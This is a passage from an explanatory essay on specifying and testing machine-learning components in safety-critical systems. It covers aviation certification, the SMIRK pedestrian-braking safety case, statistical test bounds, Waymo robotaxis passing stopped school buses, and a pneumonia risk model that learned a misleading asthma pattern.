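A person chose the label by looking at $x_0$, and the property extends that label to almost identical images. It does not constrain the network's output on a different photograph, so a network that labels every picture a car satisfies it.

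One way around this is to replace the missing formula with a second network. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include, an image generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a small picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier treats the two as one network with five meaningful inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A successful check proves something about what an image means, but only for images that the generator can draw, and nobody has a specification for the generator.

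VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language released in 2026, lets engineers write properties that relate several runs of a network to each other, which the previous version could not express. An engineer can require, for example, that an output never falls when a certain input rises, without stating the correct output for either input value. Two new sets of ACAS Xu properties in the contest exist only in this format. The gain is smaller for images, since the engineer still has to say which change to the pixels corresponds to which change in the scene.

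*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that perception networks describe the scene explicitly in terms of objects, positions and times, so that requirements such as keeping a safe distance can be specified in the same terms. A contract for each network would state the conditions it assumes, such as sensor quality and weather, and the form its output must take, including a measure of uncertainty and a way to report "unknown". Ordinary route-planning software could then be verified against requirements about objects.

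They also propose that language models draft these contracts from technical documents and point out missing assumptions. Because a model can make mistakes, other tools must check each draft for correct syntax, contradictions, links to the system's requirements and agreement with the system's actual behavior. This could save a lot of work, since ten properties took experts some effort and a vehicle would need thousands. But the checks apply to the text of the contract. Even a flawless rule about pedestrians depends on the network including them in the scene description, and there is still no formula for recognizing a pedestrian.

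Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that exact proofs will ever scale to modern networks. They argue for the more modest goal of statistical guarantees about the probability of failure on a random input, a measure that IEC 61508 already uses. Such a guarantee requires labelled examples rather than a formula that defines a car, but it is only as reliable as the available knowledge of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

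### What aviation authorities ask for

Aircraft manufacturers faced the same two obstacles. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by Delseny, Gabreau and other engineers from companies such as Airbus, Safran and Thales, lists "specifiability" and "verifiability" among seven main challenges for certification. It covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, so that the network used in flight is the same one an authority approved.

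The second issue of a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in March 2024, covers AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, but not systems that act largely on their own. EASA expects applicants to write requirements for the learned component, define its operational design domain and show that the data represent that domain completely enough. It also expects them to estimate how well the network will perform on new data and show that its output stays stable under small input changes. EASA calls this "learning assurance". A set of proved properties like those for ACAS Xu could supply part of the evidence, but for a network that processes camera images, most of it has to come from meeting the requirements on the data.

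The concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, which would turn the guidance into detailed specifications and bring the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation. Comments were due by February 2026, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to develop a learned component so that authorities can approve it. The standard was still a draft when the consultation opened.

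Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, has contributed to VNN-COMP an example of what a manufacturer might submit for approval. Its networks estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The properties require that the estimate stay stable when sensor readings shift by 5 to 40 percent, that it move in the right direction as readings change, and that it fall within an expected range under stated conditions. The inputs are again measurements with names and units.

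## A pedestrian emergency brake specified through its data

Engineers building a camera-based emergency brake have no inputs with names and units to write properties about. They have to ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. Salay and colleagues took this question from Spanfelner and others, who assessed ISO 26262 for driver assistance in 2012.

### Two answers

One answer is that no complete specification can exist, because people recognise pedestrians partly by example. A component that does the same job must then also be defined partly by examples.

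This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Research on how people sort things shows that they do not rely on a complete rule, not that none exists. The difference hardly matters in practice, because nobody has produced such a rule. Most attempts fail on cases such as someone pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair or lying on the road.

The other answer is to leave the concept undefined and specify the data, partial rules such as a maximum height, and how often the component may be wrong. Salay and colleagues accept that no dataset is complete and suggest measuring a dataset's coverage, as testers of ordinary software do. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, add that nobody can design a network's parameters in advance, so developers should at least record the training data, settings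 and random seeds that produced them. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) states the idea most directly, saying that the data "encode the requirements" for the model.

Data requirements still leave the word "pedestrian" undefined. If every pedestrian must be labelled correctly, someone has to decide who counts as one, and that decision moves from the programmer to the people who label the images. Reviewers can at least inspect the labels, while the model's parameters are hard to interpret.

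### A road with one pedestrian

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tried the second approach on a whole system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency brake that runs in a commercial driving simulator. The team, from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies, published SMIRK's code, its 185 gigabytes of images and a safety case for its learned component. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

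The developers made the operational design domain as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking, and either failure can kill. The hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as more controllable than ghost braking, because the driver can still brake for the pedestrian but can do nothing about a car that brakes by itself. In line with this judgement, the component may miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres but may produce only one false positive per 1,000 images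 within 80 metres.

This is reasonable for driver assistance. A driver whose emergency brake misses a pedestrian is no worse off than a driver without the system, provided both are equally attentive, whereas ghost braking is a danger the system adds. The same limits would make no sense in a car without a driver.

The exact numbers are less well justified. The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building the safety case for a learned component. Their requirement to find 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres repeats an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that SMIRK could meet it but did not derive it from a tolerable accident rate.

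*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates such a derivation with a stop-sign detector. Analysts decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. They then work out how far from the sign the car must start braking and how many frames the decision software needs to confirm a sign. In the example, the resulting requirement is correct detection in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. Hawkins does not give the tolerable number of misses, so a reader cannot check the arithmetic.

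### Eight figures and five shapes

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under four criteria from Ashmore and colleagues: the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Every image must be relevant, meaning that it shows a road as the car's own camera would record it. A complete dataset must include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, from all angles, and at every pace from standing still to running. The balance requirements concern age and gender. The accuracy requirements say that the box marking a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension. Testers can check an image against rules like these, but not against "recognise pedestrians".

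A traceability table connects the requirements on the component with those on the data. For instance, the limit on misses leads to a requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. These types are the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue: three women and three men in various clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. SMIRK's engineers can therefore define a pedestrian completely, which Spanfelner and colleagues doubted anyone could do, but only within the simulator, where every pedestrian is one of these eight models.

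Scripts ran each figure through 616 scenarios in which it crossed the road from either side or walked along it. Five geometric shapes also crossed the road, 20 times each, to represent objects the car must not brake for. The simulator identifies which pixels belong to a figure, so nobody had to label anything by hand.

The team trained the network on two men, one woman and the cylinder. They used two more figures and two shapes for tests during development. They kept the businesswoman, the boy, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid for the final verification, led by engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network. This is a harder test than the usual random split, which would put the same figures in both the training and test data.

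The split also undermines some of the data requirements. Children make up 12.5 percent of the figures in the whole dataset, close to their share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but the training images contain no children. The requirements also call for stationary pedestrians, but the slowest figures in the listed scenarios move at one metre per second.

Developers can easily specify more data than anyone collects. Hawkins lists six features that affect how a sign looks, such as rain, fog and damage, with three or four levels each, and requires images of every viable combination, of which there are up to 1,728. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes of sign would take about 74,000 images, but the example dataset has about 52,000. Where there are too few images of heavy rain, the developers add artificial ones, some made with generative AI.

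### From radar echo to brake

SMIRK's radar looks for objects the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a standard detection network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the network reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few written rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

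The network's answer is a box, so the team had to define when a box is right. They divided the area that the predicted box *A* shares with the true box *B* by the area the two cover together, a measure called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A value of 0.5 or more counts as a correct detection, a lower value as a false positive, and no box as a miss. A box that covers only the upper 40 percent of a pedestrian is therefore a false positive, even though braking would be correct.

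If the anomaly detector rejects an object once, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. This policy keeps the car from braking for a cone that looks human in one frame, but one mistaken rejection can also stop it from braking for a real person.

### Who gets missed

The final verification used 208,884 images, 97 percent of them with a pedestrian. The table compares the results with the written limits.

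| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false positives, and the anomaly detector solved this by rejecting every geometric shape. Within 80 metres, the detector removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses. The verification team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but SMIRK fails the last one as written. That requirement allows only 1 percent, and the team compared the result with a limit of 3 percent.

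Borg and colleagues also broke the results down by group. These figures cover all distances, including those beyond 80 metres, where SMIRK does not have to work.

| Group | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by network alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
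| Walking | 145,866 | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| Running | 56,846 | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |

The team identified children as the most problematic group and examined the results for them further. Nearly all the misses occurred more than 80 metres away, where a child fills only a few pixels. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the boy in 0.81 percent of images.

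The construction worker is the more serious case, partly because construction workers are among the people most likely to be standing in front of a car on a real road. The published table calls this group "males", but the worker is the only man in the verification data. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the anomaly detector added, all of them within 50 metres. Every figure went through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of his images must fall within that range. His miss rate there is therefore about 9 percent, above the 7 percent limit that SMIRK meets on average. This is probably because his work clothes look unlike anything the three training figures wore.

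The team also tested the complete system. Six properties of a scenario, such as the pedestrian's starting point and the speed of the car, gave 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values, and repeated each with speeds and distances randomly changed by up to 10 percent. In the 25 basic scenarios, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK detected her, but the car didn't have enough room to stop and had hardly slowed when it hit her.

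The construction worker appeared in four of the scenarios, and SMIRK passed all eight runs of them, including repeats. This does not contradict the image results, because if each run had a 9 percent chance of failure, SMIRK would still pass all eight almost half the time.

### From results to a safety case

AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Together they require 34 documents and other items of evidence. Each stage ends with an argument, drawn as a tree in which a claim branches into narrower claims until each is supported by a piece of evidence.

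The top claim in SMIRK's tree is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. It rests on the explicit assumption that the hazard analysis assigned the right requirements to the component. In one branch below it, the claim is that the requirements on misses and ghost braking validly refine "brake if and only if". The evidence for this is a formal inspection in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the document separately and then compared their findings.

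Another branch contains the claim that the data are sufficient, with the generation scripts and statistical checks as evidence. The verification branch includes the claims that the testers were independent and that the test platform represents the one on which SMIRK will operate. The final branch covers behaviour in use, and its evidence is the system tests, a log of known errors and the anomaly detector.

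An assessor who questions the 7 percent limit on misses can use this structure to trace it up to the hazard analysis, across to the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, and down to the test results. The problem with the construction worker is visible only because the team published those results by group. The tree has no step that requires anyone to look for it. The existing claim about robustness to appearance includes no number, and the tree needs a claim that SMIRK meets its limits for each type of pedestrian separately.

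### The case against the four hazards

Of the four hazards, the safety case does least about small input changes. The team followed the process in ISO 21448, which excludes deliberate attacks, and left these for later research. The robustness requirements concern posture, size and appearance, and nobody tested how the network reacts to small changes in the pixels. The case therefore assumes that if the network is correct on one image, it will also be correct on nearly identical ones. The experiments on adversarial examples give good reason to doubt this. AMLAS allows for such tests. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, testers add artificial haze to images and confirm that the detector keeps its required score up to a haze strength of 0.5.

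The data requirements take the place of the missing specification, which works here largely because the simulator defines what counts as a pedestrian. Even so, the network could not tell pedestrians from basic shapes until the team added images of cylinders to the training data. When pedestrians were the only objects on the road, a rule that detected any object worked perfectly. Borg and colleagues call it an open question how to specify what a simulated dataset must contain besides pedestrians, since nothing appears in a simulation unless someone puts it there.

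SMIRK's network is still opaque. Its outputs come without explanations, and the team judged it too complex for formal verification. They instead made everything around it traceable, from the requirements to individual code changes, and chose a simple accuracy measure that an assessor can understand. The argument that the network behaves correctly relies only on tests.

The case mostly avoids distribution shift, because the same simulator provides the training data, the tests and the conditions of use. The anomaly detector is meant to catch any shift that remains. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out the shapes. The team then limited it to the area around the detected object, which made it better at rejecting pyramids but meant it no longer covered the rest of the scene.

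### Three billion trials

Since so much rests on tests, it matters how much tests can prove. The 3/*n* bound comes from a short calculation. If a component fails in each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$, and the bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

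The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, and ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion therefore takes about three billion trials without a failure, or 4.7 billion with one. If each trial is an hour of driving, 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for about 340 years to complete three billion trials. Kuwajima and colleagues cite estimates that showing a car to be as safe as a human driver could take anywhere from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of billions of miles.

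The trials also have to be independent and representative, and most large test sets contain far fewer independent trials than images. SMIRK's 202,712 verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 scenarios, about 110 images from each, and neighbouring images are nearly identical. The images show only three different people, one of whom SMIRK handled badly, so they provide three trials of how it would perform on a new person.

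### Sharing the burden

Most engineers build the system so that no single network has to be tested to one failure in a billion. Suppose a car has two independent channels for detecting pedestrians and misses a pedestrian only if both fail. If each channel fails about once in 32,000 cases, both fail together about once in a billion, and testers can show each channel's rate with about 95,000 trials without a failure. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If 1 percent of one channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the joint rate rises to about one in three million, more than 300 times the target.

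Kuwajima and colleagues recommend checking such a design before training, by assuming an error rate for the network and calculating whether the rest of the system can compensate for it. SMIRK brakes only when the radar, network, anomaly detector and rules all permit it. The calculation would therefore show that each extra component makes ghost braking rarer but misses more frequent, and the driver is the only backup for a missed pedestrian.

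Data from cars in use can supply more trials than any test programme. A manufacturer can run a new detector in "shadow mode", in which it processes real scenes but has no control over the car. Engineers often summarise the results as a single failure rate, as in the 3/*n* calculation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object that a detector's performance depends on its surroundings, so a single rate can hide the conditions in which it fails. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy, night", and keep a separate account for each. From *r* successes and *s* failures they calculate

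$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2},\qquad E=b+\frac{u}{2}$$

Here *b* is the belief that the evidence supports, *u* is the remaining uncertainty, and *E* is the expected success rate, which is one half when there is no evidence. If the current situation is uncertain, the system divides each new observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector trained with BDD100K, a large collection of street scenes. Over all conditions, the detector found 65 percent of the people in the images, with almost no statistical uncertainty. It also found 65 percent in clear daylight, but only 58 percent on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 people and missed 17, which gives an expected rate of 25 percent, with about 1,000 times the uncertainty of the overall rate. The fog sample is small, and detections of people in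 the same image are not independent, but the gap is too large to ignore. An engineer could keep the car off the road in such fog or collect more data in those conditions.

Keeping a separate account for each situation increases the number of trials needed, because each situation needs its own evidence and the worst ones are often the rarest. Misidentifying the situation also makes the differences harder to see, since successes on clear days are then counted as successes in fog. The method is meant for field data, but the experiment used images that people had already labelled. In shadow mode, a person or another system still has to establish that the detector missed someone.

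A safety case can also change as field data come in. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that traditional safety cases assume a full specification and a design that stays fixed after approval. Their templates, written mainly for generative AI and AI agents, connect claims to monitoring results so that the case is updated with the evidence. The templates also allow comparative arguments that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Such an argument would suit an emergency brake, because a car with one can naturally be compared with the same car without it.

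Adding new results is not enough to keep such a case current. Salay and colleagues point out that training on slightly different data can produce a network with a very different internal structure, so parts of an earlier assessment are hard to reuse. If SMIRK's developers added construction workers to the training images, they would also have to repeat the tests on women and children.

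## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

The rule for stopped school buses fits in one sentence, whereas nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian. When a bus has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on its left side) extended, drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals end. All 50 US states have such a law, though details such as the treatment of divided roads vary. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, counts 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023.

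Driverless taxis from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, broke this rule more than 30 times in Austin and Atlanta between May 2025 and January 2026. Several of these violations happened after Waymo installed a software update meant to prevent them.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It passed close to students who were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

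Most of the evidence came from Austin, where the school district (Austin ISD) had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In a letter on 5 November, Waymo had said that software updates were in place. Austin ISD (2025) replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since then. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

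These five violations are weaker evidence against the update than the later ones, because Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old software. The old software can't explain the later violations. The district reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and then violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and explained the defect in its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path. The remedy prioritizes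 staying stopped for an active school bus over clearing the path.

The recall's remedy was the update that Waymo had already finished installing on 17 November, so no car had to go to a workshop.

In early December, the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that "another two or three violations" followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo described the session as joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions".

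### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

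The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there was no crash.

The NTSB is also investigating an incident that happened two days later on a route for children with special needs. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another incident on 25 March.

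On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its earlier inquiry with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. NHTSA opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing the filing, notes that the total number of incidents is confidential.

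The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so a majority after the fix does not mean that it made things worse. In Austin, the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about nine in the six or so school weeks between 17 November and 12 January, and the district recorded about five. If violations occur at random, an unchanged rate would produce five or fewer about one time in nine. Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement", but these weeks are only weak evidence of it.

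Waymo later made a stronger claim, telling Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, a period that includes about 20 school weeks. By the 3/*n* rule, no citations in 20 weeks would put the rate below about 0.15 a week with 95 percent confidence, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This estimate assumes that the claim is complete and that cameras or police caught any violations.

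### Perception, planning or the person on call

To obey the rule, a car's software must detect the bus and read its signals, predict what the bus and the people around it will do, and choose a movement. A remote assistant may also answer a question during this process. A fault at any of these points can cause the car to pass the bus, so video alone may not show which one failed.

Waymo's explanation concerns prediction and the choice of movement, and it covers only some of the reported violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. Atlanta's schools had counted six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so at least one probably happened before the August release.

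The fault that Waymo described affects cars that were already stopped or stopping. Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. In the 19 December incident, a car slowed without stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026).

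There are also signs of trouble with perception. Waymo wanted recordings of different light patterns, and on 12 January the car requested help from a human assistant in interpreting the lights. But the car had at least detected that the vehicle in front might be a school bus, and the assistant's answer was plainly wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the assistant's mistake does not explain the incidents in which no one was consulted.

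NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), addressed to Waymo and dated 3 December 2025, gives a good idea of what evidence is missing. The agency asked under what conditions the car or an assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus, and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also requested recordings of each incident, with the software's predictions and planned paths. Without these records, an outsider cannot divide the blame.

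Some of the fault may have nothing to do with machine learning. Programmers often hand-code which of two goals takes precedence, and Waymo did not say in the recall report whether its programmers had done so here. Koopman suspects that Waymo switched to end-to-end learning, but presents this as speculation.

### Why a patch proves little

If the fault lay in a learned component, developers could retrain it with more scenes of school buses, or change the loss function to penalize driving past one more heavily. Either step should reduce violations in scenes like those in the training data, but neither guarantees that the component will follow the rule in every other scene. The same parameters also determine everything else the component does, so changing them to improve its behavior around school buses can cause new mistakes in other situations.

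The feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles already existed, but by Waymo's account it caused no such behaviour until engineers changed how the software predicts other road users. Koopman concludes more broadly that the company's 100 million miles of experience are little evidence of how its current software performs, because the cars drove most of them on earlier versions. This is slightly overstated, since successive versions presumably share a good deal, but nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of the old evidence still applies.

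Nobody can specify in pixels what counts as a school bus with active signals, so the clear rule for drivers can't be turned into a clear rule about the network's inputs. Without one, engineers can't prove that a given version of the software follows the rule, as researchers did for properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance network.

Developers have to rely on tests. Waymo reported that it had validated the November update before installing it. But tests can easily miss a rare failure. Ruling out one that occurs once in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. Four hours with seven buses in a car park can produce useful training data, but not that many independent encounters.

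### What a hand-written check would solve

Engineers could instead add a separate rule, written by hand, that keeps the car from moving past a school bus with active signals whatever the rest of the software proposes. Let *m* be the share of encounters in which the car fails to recognise the signals, and *g* the share of the remaining encounters in which it recognises them and drives past anyway. If a car that misses the signals always passes the bus, then

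$$P(\text{violation})=m+(1-m)\,g$$

A correct check reduces *g* to zero. Engineers could prove this, because the check's inputs would be a few values such as "school bus: yes" and "stop arm: extended" instead of pixels. But the check does not change *m*, because it receives those values from the same perception software.

If a fleet commits ten violations in 1,000 encounters, the check prevents only those in which the software recognised the signals, which could be nine of the ten or just one. Waymo's engineers can work out the number from their recordings.

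The check would also need a policy for doubtful cases. On 12 January, a check that accepted the assistant's answer would have released the car. A stricter check could keep the car waiting until the bus drives off or the cameras clearly show that the signals have ended. This resembles the memory for road signs in production cars and has a similar drawback, because one false reading might leave the car waiting a long time for a parked bus.

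Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as active. The software would not have to interpret the bus's lights, but it would still have to recognise the bus. The cars would also block traffic more often, and Waymo's feature for priority vehicles is meant to prevent some of that blocking.

Robotaxis could depend less on cameras if they used other information. Koopman points out that school districts publish their bus stops with estimated times, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. A route planner could keep cars away from those streets at those times without any image recognition. A rule based on the timetable alone would fail when a bus was late, so live positions would be better.

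### Good averages and a broken rule

Waymo defends its cars mainly by citing their safety record. None of these incidents led to a collision, and the company says that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. In the cities where it operates, it reports 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers have. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer overall. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, goes further in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, saying that the cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and that their safety around the buses is "superior to human drivers".

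The crash figures cannot support that last claim. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so 36 deaths in ten years is about one per 800 billion miles. Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025. Over that distance, a fleet could pass stopped school buses far more often than people do and still have no such death. Its overall crash rate would hardly change.

Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. A person with an excellent driving record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, even if no child was hurt. The school district says that about 98 percent of the drivers it cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the company knew about the problem.

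Koopman also points out that Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in Austin committed 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car and meets more school buses. The 98 percent figure has a similar weakness, since many private drivers seldom get the chance to reoffend. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped school buses, but Waymo has not published that rate.

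The objection does not depend on these numbers. Safety engineers set a requirement for each hazard, and under ISO 26262 a carmaker cannot offset a brake that sometimes fails with an unusually good airbag. Unlike a driver's lapse, a software fault is present in every car with the same release, and the violations continue until someone changes the software or keeps the cars away from the situation.

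CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and that the company refused. Waymo has a serious argument for refusing, because some of its passengers would travel instead in human-driven cars, which injure more people by Waymo's own figures. The argument is much weaker against Koopman's narrower proposal to exclude stopped school buses from the operational design domain until the company can show that its cars obey the rule. Waymo could then keep operating during those hours, provided its cars avoided active bus stops and could shut down safely if they met a stopped bus anyway.

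## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Nobody outside Waymo could work out which part of its software sent cars past the school buses. In a pneumonia study of the mid-1990s, even the researchers could not work out what their most accurate models had learned, so they decided against using those models on patients.

The study, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), was meant to predict which pneumonia patients would die. High-risk patients belong in hospital, but low-risk patients are often safer at home, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking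 scores 1. On one of the study's two datasets, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. On the other, the networks led by only about 0.02.

### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

Another method in the study produced written rules that were less accurate than the networks, but that anyone could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. But asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average.

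The rule described the data correctly, but the data did not contain the probability that the hospitals needed. Writing *x* for a patient's record, they needed the first of these and had the second:

$$P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{sent home}) \qquad\qquad P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{usual care})$$

Patients with asthma usually received intensive care, so their risk of death with usual care was much lower than their risk without it. Testing the model on past patients cannot reveal this specification mismatch, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A model that has learned to rate asthma patients as lower risk even scores slightly better on such a test than one that has not.

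The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns needed fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that someone could change by hand.

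### A model made of curves

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset with a method nearly as easy to interpret as logistic regression. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9 percent) died. Each record has 46 inputs, including age, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

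Their model is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It calculates the probability of death *p* from a sum of separate terms:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

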